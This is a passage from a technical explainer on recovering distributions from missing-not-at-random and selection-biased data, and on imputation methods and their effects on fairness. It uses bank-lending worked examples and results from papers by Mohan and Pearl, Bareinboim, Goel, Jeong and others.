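Most software for missing data assumes MAR, but some quantities are recoverable when the data are MNAR. For example, suppose some loan applicants hide their income because it is low, but people with the same income repay equally often whether or not they report it. Then repayment is independent of R given income, and P(Y | I) = P(Y | I*, R = 0). The bank can learn how repayment depends on income from the complete rows alone, as long as some people at each income level report theirs, but it cannot learn how many applicants have low incomes.

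Two incomplete columns can also each depend on the other. Say that people with large savings W tend to skip the income question, and people with high incomes tend to skip the savings question. Neither column can be repaired first, because the cause of its blanks is itself partly blank. Mohan and Pearl get around this by working out how likely each kind of row is to be complete:

P(I, W) = P(I, W, R_I = 0, R_W = 0) / [P(R_I = 0 | W, R_W = 0) × P(R_W = 0 | I, R_I = 0)]

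The numerator is the share of all rows that are complete and have those two values. The denominator is the chance that a person with those values answers both questions. The bank can estimate the denominator's first factor from people who reported their savings, and the second from people who reported their income.

Mohan and Pearl prove a rule for graphs in which no missingness indicator directly affects another. The full joint distribution is recoverable if and only if no incomplete variable is connected to its own indicator, either directly or through a path whose intermediate nodes are all recorded colliders. A hidden common cause of a variable and its indicator counts as a direct connection.

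That last clause is demanding because, in the savings example, it requires that nothing unrecorded, such as distrust of banks among poorer people, affects both a person's income and whether they report it. Nabi, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) have derived many recoverability results themselves, but in *Response to Discussions of "Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models"* they say hidden common causes are much more plausible than their absence. They ask whether analysts rule out these causes because they believe there are none or only to get an answer. They suggest repeating an analysis under many different recoverable graphs to see how much the answer changes.

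### Variables that cause their own missingness

The simplest case that blocks recovery is an arrow from income to its own indicator, I → R. Out of 100 applicants, 30 might report a high income, 30 a low income, and 40 nothing. If high and low earners are equally likely not to answer, 50 of the 100 have high incomes. If only high earners leave the question blank, 70 have high incomes, and if only low earners do, 30 have high incomes. All three populations fit the graph and produce the same data. A sample of a million applicants would give the bank a more precise estimate of the 30:30:40 proportions, but it still wouldn't show which population the bank has.

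Nabi and colleagues note that when a graph has such an arrow, the full distribution can never be recovered without further assumptions, so the bank has to make some. They also agree that these arrows matter in practice, with income surveys and sensitive health questions as common examples.

The most direct remedy is to go back to a random sample of the people who did not answer and find out their incomes. Statisticians call this *double sampling*. It costs money, and some people will refuse again.

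Another remedy is to use a recorded variable that is related to income but affects reporting only through income. Mohan and Pearl's example is work experience E, in the graph E → I → R. The bank knows the experience of every applicant. Because E is independent of R given I, it can also learn from the complete rows how common long experience is at each income level. If p is the unknown share of applicants with high incomes, then

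P(E = long) = P(E = long | I = high) × p + P(E = long | I = low) × (1 − p).

For example, 50% of all applicants may have long experience, compared with 70% of those who report high incomes and 20% of those who report low ones. If p is the share of all applicants with high incomes, then 0.5 = 0.7p + 0.2(1 − p), so p = 60%, regardless of the share of high incomes among people who answered.

This works only if the share of experienced applicants differs enough between income levels. When the two shares are 70% and 20%, an error of one percentage point in the overall share moves p by two points. If they were 51% and 49%, the same error would move p by 50 points. If they were equal, the equation would have no unique solution. The assumption that experience affects reporting only through income is also hard to check.

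Wang, Liu and Luo (2026), in *Selecting among Missingness Models for Sequential Outcomes with Nonignorable Nonresponse*, extend this idea to two outcomes measured one after the other, where at least one affects its own missingness. They apply it to Job Corps, a US training programme, using participants' qualifications at 30 months and earnings in the fourth year. People who skipped the first survey may be more likely to skip the second, or people's qualifications may affect whether they answer the second. Wang and colleagues represent each possibility with its own graph and prove that, in both, the full distribution is recoverable if background variables vary enough with the later outcome. If earnings fall into five bands, for example, the background variables need at least five distinct combinations of values, and the distribution of earnings must differ enough between combinations for the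 equations to have one solution.

Wang and colleagues also offer a test for choosing between the graphs. It first checks whether the data can distinguish the two fitted models and, if so, tests which is closer to the data. This is useful when an analyst has two serious candidates, but it does not cover the possibility that both effects operate at once, and the better candidate may still be wrong.

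### What a selected file shows by itself

When people are missing from the data entirely, the central result is Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl's proof that P(y | x) can be recovered from the selected data alone if and only if Y is independent of S given X.

If Y is independent of S given X, then P(y | x) = P(y | x, S = 1), and the bank can estimate the right-hand side from its file. If the independence fails, no calculation can recover P(y | x) from the selected data alone. Bareinboim and colleagues prove this by constructing, for every type of graph in which a path between Y and S stays open given X, two populations that have the same selected data but different values of P(y | x).

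In a simple case, the graph has an arrow from the outcome to selection into the data, Y → S. For example, a bank might have sold most of its bad loans to a debt collector and deleted the records. If half of all its borrowers repaid, and it kept the records of 80% of those who repaid and 20% of those who defaulted, the repayment rate in the file would be 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 80%. The file would look the same if 80% of all borrowers had repaid and the bank had deleted records at random. Both populations fit the graph, because an arrow allows for an effect without requiring one, so the true repayment rate can't be recovered from the file and the graph alone.

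Some comparisons remain correct even under this kind of selection. Suppose that in a file of 100 such borrowers, 60 of the 80 who repaid had steady jobs, as did 5 of the 20 who defaulted. The odds of repayment are 60 to 5 with a steady job and 20 to 15 without one, so the *odds ratio* is nine. Deleting defaulters makes the file's repayment rates wrong, but it changes both odds by the same factor as long as selection depends only on the outcome, so the odds ratio is also nine in the population.

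### Adding figures from outside the file

*External data* are figures about the target population from a source free of the selection being corrected, such as a census. They can make up for a failed independence. The bank needs a set of variables C that, together with X, makes Y independent of S. The file must contain C, X and Y, and the outside source must contain C and X. Then

P(y | x) = Σ_c P(y | x, c) P(c | x) = Σ_c P(y | x, c, S = 1) P(c | x).

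The first step splits the population by C, and the second uses the independence. The file shows how people in each group behave, and the outside source gives the size of each group.

A variant of the steady-job example illustrates the formula. Group 1 has 200 applicants, half of whom have steady jobs. Those with steady jobs repay 90% of the time, and the others 60%. The bank approves all 100 applicants with steady jobs and a random 20 of the others, so the file contains 120 people, of whom 102 (85%) repaid. Here x is the group and c is the job. The outside source shows that half the group has steady jobs, so the corrected rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 75%, which matches the true repayment rate for all 200 applicants.

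The bank's original policy approved nobody in group 1 without a steady job, so the file has no repayment rate for these people. This violates positivity, and the formula fails. The bank could use the 60% repayment rate from group 0, but only by assuming that people without steady jobs repay equally often in both groups. Otherwise, it would have to lend to some people in group 1 without steady jobs to learn how often they repay.

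C must block the paths between selection and the outcome, but it does not have to include every cause of selection. If the bank cannot get outside figures on one cause, another variable on the same path may work instead. Bareinboim and colleagues reduce the search for C to a single check. The analyst takes all the variables available in both sources that are ancestors of X, Y or S, and tests whether these variables, together with X, separate Y from S. If the full set does not separate them, no subset will.

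The lending graph from the interviews with officers fails the check. Neither the file nor a census records family help U, so outside figures on jobs and incomes cannot block the path S ← U → Y.

Sometimes the outside source has the outcome instead. In the example of the deleted records, selection depends only on Y, so X is independent of S given Y, and the bank can reverse the calculation:

P(y | x) = P(x | y, S = 1) P(y) / Σ_y′ P(x | y′, S = 1) P(y′).

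In the file, 60 of the 65 borrowers with steady jobs repaid, or 92%. Of all the borrowers in the file who repaid, 75% had steady jobs, compared with 25% of those who defaulted. If a credit bureau reports that half of all borrowers repaid, the corrected repayment rate for borrowers with steady jobs is 75%.

With many or continuous features, the sums over c become impractical. *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias and Confounding* (Hafer and Marx, 2025) describes an alternative by Boeken and colleagues from 2023. The analyst fits a regression that predicts the outcome from X and C in the selected data, applies it to everyone in the outside source, and fits a second regression of those predictions on X alone. Hafer and Marx's own estimator varies less from sample to sample and can handle a hidden common cause of X and Y if a recorded variable blocks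 its influence. Their example is the effect of income on loan default, where financial literacy affects both.

Fairness definitions that use the "do" notation, such as interventional fairness, require causal effects and not just conditional probabilities. Selection and hidden common causes can both interfere with estimating these effects. *Recovering Causal Effects from Selection Bias* (Bareinboim and Tian, 2015) shows exactly which effects can be recovered when the graph has no hidden common causes, and gives sufficient conditions for recovering them when it does. *Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (He, Wang and Li, 2025) gives similar conditions for experiments whose participants are a selected group.

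### Decisions by rules, by people and by both

Goel and colleagues applied this theory to common ways that institutions create training data. In all their graphs, a past decision determines whether a person's whole row is in the data, and the features X affect both that decision and the outcome Y. The graphs differ in who made the decision and what information it was based on.

| Who made the past decisions | Y given X and A | Y given X | Mix of X and A among applicants |
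|---|---|---|---|
| A rule; A affects Y only through X | Recoverable | Recoverable | Not recoverable |
| A rule; A also affects Y directly | Recoverable | Not recoverable | Not recoverable |
| A person; unrecorded facts affect the decision and X | Recoverable | Recoverable | Not recoverable |
| A person; unrecorded facts affect the decision and Y | Not recoverable | Not recoverable | Not recoverable |
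| A person with a score; unrecorded facts affect the decision and X | Recoverable | Recoverable | Not recoverable |
| A person with a score; unrecorded facts affect the decision and Y | Not recoverable | Not recoverable | Not recoverable |

The last column is the same in every row because the features directly affect who is in the file, much as a person's income can affect whether its value is missing. The bank cannot tell from approved applicants alone how many people with unsteady jobs applied.

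For the second row, Goel and colleagues proved that the obvious estimate of P(Y | X) is wrong but left open whether a better one exists. The theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues shows that no estimate from the file alone can work, because the path S ← A → Y stays open when only X is held fixed. The other entries for Y given X in rows three to six follow from the same theorem.

Positivity limits how far the first row helps automated lenders. If a bank refuses everyone below a cut-off, nobody below it appears in the data. The bank can then recover repayment rates only for the kinds of people it used to approve, and any prediction about the rest is an extrapolation.

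Human decisions cause more trouble when people act on information that nobody recorded. Goel and colleagues take an example from research on bail, where a judge can see whether a defendant's family came to court, and family support may also affect whether the defendant reoffends. The bank's officers are in the same position when they hear about help from an applicant's family. Among applicants with the same job and income, half might have such help. If 90% of those with help and 50% of those without it would repay, the true repayment rate is 70%. If officers approve 80% of the applicants with help and 20% of the others, 80% of the approved applicants have help, and the repayment rate in the file is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%. The file would look the same if officers had ignored family help and 82% of all such applicants would have repaid.

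If officers required family help only in group 1, the file would distort the comparison between groups, as it did with steady jobs, but the bank would have no recorded variable it could use to correct the distortion.

Unrecorded information does less harm if it affects the outcome only through recorded features. For example, family connections might help someone get a better-paid job and also impress the officer, but make no further difference to repayment. Once income is held fixed, knowing about the connections would not improve the prediction, so P(Y | X, A) remains recoverable. Giving the officer a computer-generated score doesn't affect whether P(Y | X, A) is recoverable in either case. The score depends on recorded features, so it opens no new path, but it doesn't close the path through what the officer knows.

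Goel and colleagues recommend two changes in how institutions collect data. A bank can keep the applications it refuses, so that it knows the mix of applicants directly, and record what its officers learn in interviews, so that a previously unrecorded cause can be included as a feature. Researchers can also use random differences between decision makers, such as the chance assignment of applicants to strict and lenient officers.

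Keeping refused applications would also let the bank compute fairness measures that depend on Y, provided that P(Y | X, A) is recoverable. For a model that uses only X, the true positive rate of group a is

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, a) = Σ_x P(Ŷ = 1 | x) P(Y = 1 | x, a) P(x | a) / Σ_x P(Y = 1 | x, a) P(x | a).

The repayment probabilities come from the file, and P(x | a) comes from the kept applications. For the model that approves exactly the people with steady jobs, this gives the correct figure for group 1, 0.45 / 0.75 = 60%. The estimate from the approved applicants alone was 100%.

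### Which way the arrow between X and Y points

The third row of the table depends on X causing Y, as when income (X) affects repayment (Y). In other settings Y causes X, and Goel and colleagues mention the example of a test, where a person's skill (Y) affects their score (X).

Coaching might raise scores without raising skill, and recruiters might prefer people from a well-known coaching school. The score X is then a collider on the path S ← coaching → X ← Y, where S is selection into the recruiters' file and Y is skill. Holding the score fixed opens this path, because if two people have the same score, the one without coaching is probably more skilled. If recruiters favoured coached people, the people in their file will on average be less skilled than others with the same scores. P(Y | X, A) was recoverable when the arrow ran from X to Y, but now it cannot be recovered from the file alone.

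A developer would miss this by treating "predict Y from X" as the same problem whatever the variables are. It helps to check whether each feature came before the outcome or is a symptom of it.

### An experiment with deleted rows

To see how much selection matters for existing fairness methods, Goel and colleagues needed data with and without the missing people, so they removed rows from two complete public data sets: Adult, where the task is to predict high income, and COMPAS. They trained a simple classifier and deleted from the training data everyone whose predicted chance of the favourable outcome was below a threshold, 0.06 for Adult and 0.55 for COMPAS, but left the test data complete. Then they trained several published fairness methods on the remaining training data.

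The table shows the size of the gap between groups, but not its direction, for two methods that adjust a model's decisions after training. Pleiss and colleagues' method equalises one type of error rate, and Kamiran and colleagues' method changes decisions about borderline cases to bring approval rates closer together.

| Method and measure | Adult, training | Adult, test | COMPAS, training | COMPAS, test |
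|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleiss, false positive rates | 0.007 | 0.073 | 0.002 | 0.061 |
| Pleiss, false negative rates | 0.003 | 0.038 | 0.006 | 0.099 |
| Kamiran, approval rates | 0.039 | 0.114 | 0.023 | 0.265 |

With Pleiss and colleagues' method, the gap in false positive rates on the Adult dataset was ten times as large on the full test data as on the censored training data. A developer who looked only at the training figures would have thought the method had solved the problem.

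These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the deleted rows, because a model usually does somewhat worse on new data anyway. Tests of a method by Kamiran and Calders that reweights the training data give better evidence. Goel and colleagues trained a model with this method once on the complete data and once on the censored data, and tested both versions on the same complete test set. Censoring increased the gap in true positive rates from 0.029 to 0.133 on Adult and from 0.011 to 0.227 on COMPAS. The gap in approval rates more than tripled on Adult and about doubled on COMPAS.

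A classifier by Celis and colleagues is an exception to Goel and colleagues' statement that all the methods suffered. It aims to keep the ratio between the groups' false discovery rates above 0.8. The ratio was 0.63 on the censored training data and 0.68 on the Adult test data, so the classifier missed its target both times but did not get worse on the test data.

The deletions followed an automatic rule based on recorded features, so no hidden information was involved. The damage came from the changed mix of people and the absence of anyone below the threshold. Real lending data may have both problems as well as unrecorded reasons for approval. However, Goel and colleagues chose the deletion rule, and a milder one would have done less damage.

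### Hiring in stages with recoverable quantities only

When a distribution cannot be recovered from the data, a developer can design a method that does not need it. Goel and colleagues do this for a two-stage hiring process. A recruitment agency sees features X₁, such as education, and forwards some candidates to an employer. The employer collects further features X₂, such as references, and hires some of those candidates. The outcome Y, whether a person does the job well, is known only for those hired.

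An earlier algorithm by Emelianov and colleagues finds the best fair rules for both stages together, but it needs the joint distribution of X₁ and X₂ among all candidates. That distribution is not recoverable, because both sets of features affect who gets through. The chance of success given the features is recoverable. If the decisions depend only on recorded features, P(Y | X₁, X₂) is the same among people the employer hired as among everyone else with those features. For the first stage,

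P(Y | X₁) = Σ_x₂ P(Y | X₁, x₂) P(x₂ | X₁).

The second factor requires X₂ for everyone the agency forwarded, as the proof by Goel and colleagues shows. If the employer keeps records only of the people it hires, the references in those records will be unusually good, and the first-stage probabilities will be wrong.

Their algorithm, called DF² for "detail-free, decentralized and fair", solves a separate problem at each stage. Each candidate j who reaches the stage has an estimated chance of success p_j, based on the features known so far. The algorithm chooses the probability d_j of selecting each candidate so that

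- the expected share of good workers among those selected is as high as possible;
- the stage selects a fixed fraction of the original pool;
- the groups satisfy a fairness constraint.

For demographic parity, the average d_j must be the same in each group. For equal opportunity, the ratio Σ d_j p_j / Σ p_j must be the same, where both sums run over the members of a group. If three candidates from one group have success chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, selecting only the first gives an expected true positive rate of 0.9 / 2.0, or 45%. All these conditions are linear in d_j, so standard software can solve the problem.

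The sums run over the current candidates, whose features the agency or employer can see, so the mix of candidates comes from the actual pool and the training data supply only the probabilities p_j. The stages don't need to share data or coordinate their rules.

The price is that the agency may reject someone whom the employer, knowing more, would have wanted. Goel and colleagues bound this risk under what they call the *coherent features* assumption: a higher score at the second stage never makes it less likely that the person passed the first. If r₁ and r₂ are a candidate's estimated chances of success at the two stages, and δ₁ and δ₂ are the cut-offs for the candidate's group, the probability of a worse decision than the best possible one is at most

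P(r₁ < δ₁ | r₂ = δ₂).

This is the chance that a person who is only just good enough for the job fails the first stage. It is small if the two scores usually agree, or if the first stage is lenient and the second strict. The assumption could fail if, for example, the agency's criteria penalise career changers who later turn out to have the best references.

Goel and colleagues compared DF² with Emelianov and colleagues' algorithm on Adult, COMPAS and German credit. They selected 30% of people in the end, after letting between 30% and 100% through the first stage. DF² matched the other algorithm's precision (the share of selected people who had good outcomes) under both fairness constraints. With three stages, it did slightly worse on German credit. Enforcing fairness at every stage gave slightly lower precision than enforcing it only at the end.

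The test was fairly easy, with at most six yes-or-no features per data set and no unrecorded information. In real hiring, an interviewer's unrecorded impression may affect both the decision and later success on the job. The success probabilities would then fall under the fourth row of the table, and DF² would depend on a quantity that cannot be recovered from the data.

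## Filling in missing values

Most learning algorithms need a complete table, so developers usually fill each blank with an estimate before training a model, which is called *imputation*. When a quantity is recoverable, imputation can carry out the same calculation as the recovery formula. To fill in missing incomes, for example, the analyst groups people by type, estimates each group's income distribution from the people who answered, and fills in the group's blanks from that distribution. The result is right only if the analyst has grouped people by the right variables.

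### Choosing predictors from the graph

The predictors should make income independent of its missingness indicator R. Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*, prove that an extra variable can introduce bias that would not otherwise exist, although some statisticians advise imputing from every variable in the file. They separate *target variables*, whose joint distribution the analyst wants to know, from *auxiliary variables*, which only help to fill in the targets. Their rule for auxiliary variables with no missing values is to keep those from which a chain of arrows leads to a target variable or to a target's missingness indicator, and to drop the rest. If any set of auxiliary variables makes the data MAR, this set does too, except in special cases where a cause stops operating once a value is missing.

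The two graphs about homeowners in the previous section illustrate the rule. The analyst keeps home ownership as a predictor if it affects whether people report their income, but drops it if unrecorded carefulness affects both ownership and reporting. In the second case, imputing from home ownership would put the share of high incomes at 60% when it is actually 70%.

To apply the rule, an analyst must know which variables affect the targets or their missingness, but not how all the variables affect one another. Mathur and colleagues tried it on a Stockholm survey of changes in people's sexual identity. The rule excluded income, and including income moved the estimated effects towards zero. Nobody knows the true effects, so the case for excluding income depends on the causal graph.

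Sometimes a variable is needed for imputation but should be left out of the later analysis. Zhang, Dashti and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of auxiliary variables in multiple imputation*, use the example of whether cannabis use in adolescence harms mental health at age 20. Sleep problems may affect both mental health and whether a person answers the final survey, so the analyst needs them to fill in missing mental health scores. But cannabis may harm mental health partly by disturbing sleep, and holding sleep fixed in the analysis would remove that part of the harm from the estimate. With imputation, the analyst can use sleep to fill in the scores and then leave sleep out of the analysis.

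### An example with 1,000 applicants

Suppose group b has 1,000 applicants, half in steady work and half in casual work. The bank knows everyone's job type, which affects both their income and whether they report it.

| | Steady work | Casual work | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Have a high income | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Reported their income | 450 | 150 | 600 |
| Reported a high income | 360 | 30 | 390 |
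| Left the box blank | 50 | 350 | 400 |

The true share with high incomes is 50%. The bank could estimate it in three ways:

- Complete rows only: 390 of the 600 people who answered have high incomes, or 65%. This is too high because steady workers answer more often.
- The commonest value: most reported incomes are high, so the bank enters "high" in all 400 blanks and gets 790 out of 1,000, or 79%.
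- Imputation within job type: 80% of steady workers who answered have high incomes, and 20% of casual workers. The bank therefore enters "high" for 40 of the 50 blanks among steady workers and 70 of the 350 among casual workers. The total is 390 + 40 + 70 = 500, or 50%.

Filling in missing incomes with the most common value could make a model unfair. Suppose that high earners repay 90% of the time and low earners 60%, whatever their job or group, and that everyone in group a reports their income. In group b, 790 people now appear to have high incomes, but 290 of them really have low ones. Group b's apparent high earners therefore repay 79% of the time, compared with 90% for group a's high earners. A model that used both group and income would underestimate how likely the real high earners in group b are to repay.

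Now suppose that income itself affects reporting: 90% of high earners and 30% of low earners report their incomes, whatever their job. The bank gets 450 high and 150 low incomes, so the complete rows put the share of high earners at 75%. Among people who answered, 360 of 390 steady workers (92%) and 90 of 210 casual workers (43%) have high incomes. Imputing within job type gives an overall share of about 68%, which is closer to the true 50% because job type is related to income, but still far from it. The data are MNAR, and the bank would need one of the remedies from the previous section, such as following up people who did not answer.

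Some MNAR data are easier to impute than others. *Recursive Equations For Imputation Of Missing Not At Random Data* (2025) uses independences from the missingness graph to fill in values when one incomplete variable affects whether another is missing.

### Best guesses or random draws

If the bank fills in each blank with the most likely value for the person's job type, all 50 steady workers with blanks get "high" and all 350 casual workers with blanks get "low", which makes the overall share of high incomes 44%. To get 50%, the bank has to assign "high" to a random 80% of these steady workers and a random 20% of these casual workers.

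Van Buuren (2026), in *Predicting missing values. A good idea?*, compared best guesses with random draws for filling in a numerical variable. Half its values were missing, and whether a value was missing depended on a recorded predictor. The table shows results for a variable that was only weakly related to its predictors. missForest, a popular imputation program, makes best guesses with random forests, while mice, another popular program, draws at random.

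| | True | Best guess | Random draw | missForest | mice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.04 | 0.83 | 1.04 | 0.86 | 1.03 |
| Share above the true top-10% cut-off | 10.0% | 3.9% | 10.1% | 4.7% | 10.0% |
| Correlation with a predictor | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Mean squared error of imputed values | – | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.81 |

Filling blanks with best guesses gives half the squared error of filling them with random draws, and machine learning researchers commonly rank imputation methods by squared error. But best guesses pull everyone with a blank towards the average, so too few people pass a high cut-off and relationships look stronger than they are. If one group leaves more blanks, its members will seem more alike than they are. The distortions were much smaller when the variable was closely related to its predictors.

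Best guesses have the advantage of being more accurate for each individual and the same on every run. With a single random draw, an applicant could get a loan on one run and be refused on the next.

### One imputation or several

*Multiple imputation* reduces this arbitrariness and also shows how uncertain the filled-in values are. The usual procedure is:

1. Fit a model that predicts each incomplete column from the others, and go through the columns repeatedly until the imputed values settle down. Statisticians call this *chained equations*.
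2. Draw the missing values at random from the fitted models. Repeat to produce several complete tables, varying the fitted models slightly to reflect their own uncertainty.
3. Run the analysis on each table.
4. Combine the results by Rubin's rules, which average the estimates and add up two sources of error.

For example, the share of high incomes might be 48%, 49%, 50%, 51% and 52% in five tables. The combined estimate is 50%, and its variance is W + (1 + 1/5)B, where W is the ordinary sampling variance and B is the variance between the five estimates. W and B are both about 2.5 squared percentage points, so the standard error is √5.5, or 2.3 points. An analyst with only one table would report a standard error of 1.6 points, which understates the uncertainty.

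To predict repayment, the bank can average a model's scores over several imputations of an applicant's missing values. A casual worker with a blank income has a 20% chance of a high income, so the correct repayment probability is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%. A single random draw gives 90% or 60%, and filling in the most likely income always gives 60%. The average over many draws is close to 66%.

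Imputing several times takes more computing and is harder to explain to an applicant. It also does not help if the graph is wrong. In the MNAR version of the example, every imputed table would put the share of high incomes at around 68%, and the small differences between tables would make that figure look reliable.

Zhang and colleagues add that the imputation model should allow for every relationship in the later analysis. If income matters more for repayment in one group than in the other, the imputation model has to let that relationship differ by group. Otherwise the imputed rows will shrink the difference the analyst wants to measure.

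### Whether to impute from A

In the lending graph, sex affects both income and whether people report it, so the bank needs A to impute income correctly. Jeong, Wang and Calmon (2021), in *Fairness without Imputation*, work out what can happen without it. They take the simplest case, in which the imputer has no other features, enters one number in every blank, and data are MCAR within each group. If it chooses the number with the smallest average squared error over the blanks, the two groups' errors differ by

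|(p₁ − p₀)(m₁ − m₀)² + Var₀ − Var₁|,

where p is each group's share of the blanks, m is its mean and Var is its variance.

Suppose two equally large groups have mean incomes of $50,000 and $30,000 with the same variance, and leave 10% and 40% of their incomes blank. The poorer group has 80% of the blanks, so the best single value to fill in is 0.2 × $50,000 + 0.8 × $30,000 = $34,000. On average, this is $16,000 too low for the richer group but only $4,000 too high for the poorer one. Imputing separately for each group removes both errors.

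Jeong and colleagues recommend imputing values separately for each group when group means differ, if this is legal and ethical. A bank may not want to assign a woman a lower income just because other women earn less, and the law may restrict its use of data on sex. Estimates for small groups are also noisy. One compromise is to use group membership when preparing the training data but not when scoring applicants, but the imputed values in training and scoring will then differ.

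### Whether to impute from Y

Leaving repayment out of the imputation weakens the relationship between income and repayment in the completed table. In the MAR version of the example, the imputer picks 70 of the 350 casual workers with blanks at random and gives them a high income. Those 70 people repay 66% of the time, as do the other 280. When the people who answered are included, casual workers with a "high" income in the completed table repay 73% of the time and those with a "low" income 64%, compared with true rates of 90% and 60%. A casual worker who reports a high income would get too low a score because other casual workers left their income blank.

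Imputing from Y avoids this. Among casual workers, 27% of those who repaid have high incomes, compared with 6% of those who defaulted. Drawing incomes at those rates restores the 90% and 60%. If the analyst wants the joint distribution of income and repayment, Y is also what Mathur and colleagues call a target variable, so it belongs in the imputation model. Imputing from Y can still cause bias if something unrecorded, such as carefulness, affects both repayment and reporting, because Y is then a collider.

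At deployment, nobody knows whether a new applicant will repay, so the bank can't use Y to fill in that applicant's missing values. If it uses Y to fill in its test data, the answer leaks into the features. The model will seem able to sort casual workers with blank incomes into people who repay 90% and 60% of the time, although in use it will have only their job type to go on. The test results will overstate the model's performance, especially for the group with the most blanks.

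Jeong and colleagues prove a bound on the harm from using different imputation methods in training and in use. If data are MCAR within each group, the performance gap between groups in use is at most the gap in training plus

K Σ_a p_a D_a.

Here K is the largest possible loss on one person, p_a is the share of group a with a missing value, and D_a measures how differently the two methods fill in that group's data. The bound is a worst case, but one constructed example reaches it, in which a model with no gap in training has the largest possible gap in use.

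In the income example, the bank can use Y to fill in the training data, then impute new applicants' incomes from job type alone and average the model's scores across the imputed incomes. The model learns the correct rates of 90% and 60%, and a casual worker with a blank income gets the correct score of 66%. The bank should prepare its test data the same way as new applications, without Y.

### Weighting an imputer towards people with blanks

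In the example with mean incomes of $50,000 and $30,000, a real imputer would not find the best single number, because it has only the incomes of people who answered. The richer group answers more often, so those incomes average $42,000, which is $12,000 too high for the poorer group, where most of the missing values are.

Shannon, Liu and Reluga (2026), in *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation*, correct for this by giving each person who answered the weight

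w(x) = P(R = 1 | x) / P(R = 0 | x),

the odds that someone with the same other features x would leave the value blank. In the example, the weights are 0.1/0.9 for the richer group and 0.4/0.6 for the poorer one, and the weighted average is $34,000. The method assumes MAR, and that some people of every type answered.

For a table with several incomplete columns, the algorithm starts by filling each blank with its column's mean. It then takes the incomplete columns in turn:

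1. Fit a logistic regression that predicts whether the value is missing from the other columns.
2. Convert the predicted probabilities to weights, and limit the most extreme ones.
3. Fit the imputation model to the observed values with these weights, raised to a power γ between 0 and 1. Cross-validation chooses γ, and a lower value makes the weights more equal.
4. Replace the column's imputed values with the new predictions.

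It repeats the cycle until the values stop changing much.

Shannon and colleagues compared weighted and unweighted versions of three types of imputer on eight data sets, usually with 30% of values missing in the affected columns. Weighting reduced the typical error (root mean squared error) by 3% on average, with reductions in 20 of the 24 combinations of imputer and data set. It also reduced the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the distribution of imputed values is from the true one, by 7% on average.

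The gains from weighting were larger for linear imputers than for random forests and neural networks. A flexible model can fit each type of person separately, so it matters less which type is most common in the training rows. In the two-group example, an imputer that used the group would get both means right without weights. Weighting also helped little when data were close to MCAR, and it could make neural networks worse by destabilizing their estimates.

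Better imputation did not always improve the later predictions. In a letter-recognition task, the accuracy of XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, varied by only 0.3% between imputers. Logistic regression gained more from weighting. Shannon and colleagues did not measure fairness, but the method should matter most for groups with many missing values whose features differ from those of people who answer.

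### Learning the graph while imputing

These methods leave the choice of predictors to the analyst. *MIRACLE* (Kyono, Bellot and colleagues, 2021) aims to learn a missingness graph and fill in the data at the same time. Using only observed values can create false correlations, so the algorithm is designed to predict each missing value from its direct causes instead of from everything correlated with it.

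MIRACLE works as follows:

1. Another imputer, such as missForest, fills in the table.
2. One neural network predicts each column from the others, and a second predicts the chance that each incomplete value is missing. Each prediction has its own input layer, and the columns with non-zero weights there count as its direct causes.
3. Training minimises a loss with three parts, which the next paragraphs explain.
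4. Every ten passes through the data, new predictions replace the imputed values. Training continues until these values settle down.

The loss is L + β₁C + β₂M. L measures how badly the networks predict the observed values and the pattern of blanks. C is a penalty for cycles, such as income affecting job type and job type affecting income. If B is the matrix of learned links between n nodes, including the missingness indicators, then

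h(B) = Tr(exp(B ∘ B)) − n

is zero exactly when the graph has no cycles, and C = h²/2 + h. The symbol ∘ means multiplying matching entries, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal.

M compares two estimates of each incomplete column's mean and penalises the squared difference. One is the average of the imputation network's predictions for everyone. The other is the average of the observed values, with each person weighted by 1/P(R = 0). In the MAR version of the income example, the 360 high incomes among steady workers are weighted by 1/0.9 and the 30 among casual workers by 1/0.3, which gives 400 + 100 = 500 high incomes out of 1,000. If the network's predictions averaged 65%, the penalty would push that average towards 50%.

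Like MVPC, MIRACLE assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that no variable affects its own missingness. It also assumes that variables without causes in the graph have no blanks. Avoiding cycles does not guarantee that arrows point the right way, because job type → income and income → job type are each free of cycles. If MIRACLE correctly learns that income affects repayment, it will not use repayment to impute income, so it will weaken their relationship as described above.

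Kyono and colleagues applied MIRACLE to the output of six imputers on simulated data and ten public data sets, usually with 30% of values missing. It never increased an imputer's average error on the public data. Gains were minimal under MCAR but substantial under MAR and MNAR on some data sets, such as Abalone and Energy. The next table shows the typical error under MAR when MIRACLE started from missForest, with and without each penalty.

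| | Abalone | Energy | Yeast | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty for cycles | 0.521 | 0.147 | 0.984 | 0.745 |
| Without the penalty on means | 0.312 | 0.132 | 0.988 | 0.724 |
| Full MIRACLE | 0.222 | 0.065 | 0.950 | 0.722 |

Both penalties seem to help on Abalone, but the results for Energy varied a lot between runs, and the penalty on means made almost no difference for wine quality.

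It is less clear that MIRACLE succeeds by finding causes. In one simulation, whether a variable was missing depended on one of its direct causes. MIRACLE reduced the error from 1.31 to 0.49, while an imputer that used only the true direct causes had an error of 0.98, so something else, perhaps the penalty on means, must have contributed. The learned graph also matched the true graph poorly in small samples, scoring 0.25 with 1,000 rows compared with 0.91 with 5,000.

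In the MNAR tests, a value could affect whether it was missing, which violates one of MIRACLE's assumptions. With this type of missingness, the error in the simulation above fell from 1.76 to 1.59. Kyono and colleagues also did not test whether MIRACLE makes models fairer.

### Decision trees that accept blanks

Jeong and colleagues argue that developers should not separate imputation from training. They prove that, whatever imputation method a developer uses, at least one type of model trained on the imputed data cannot be both accurate and fair. The proof uses an extreme case with two types of model. One feature is missing for everyone, and one type of model ignores that feature, so no imputed value could help it. The proof rules out a universal guarantee but provides little information about how ordinary imputation methods perform.

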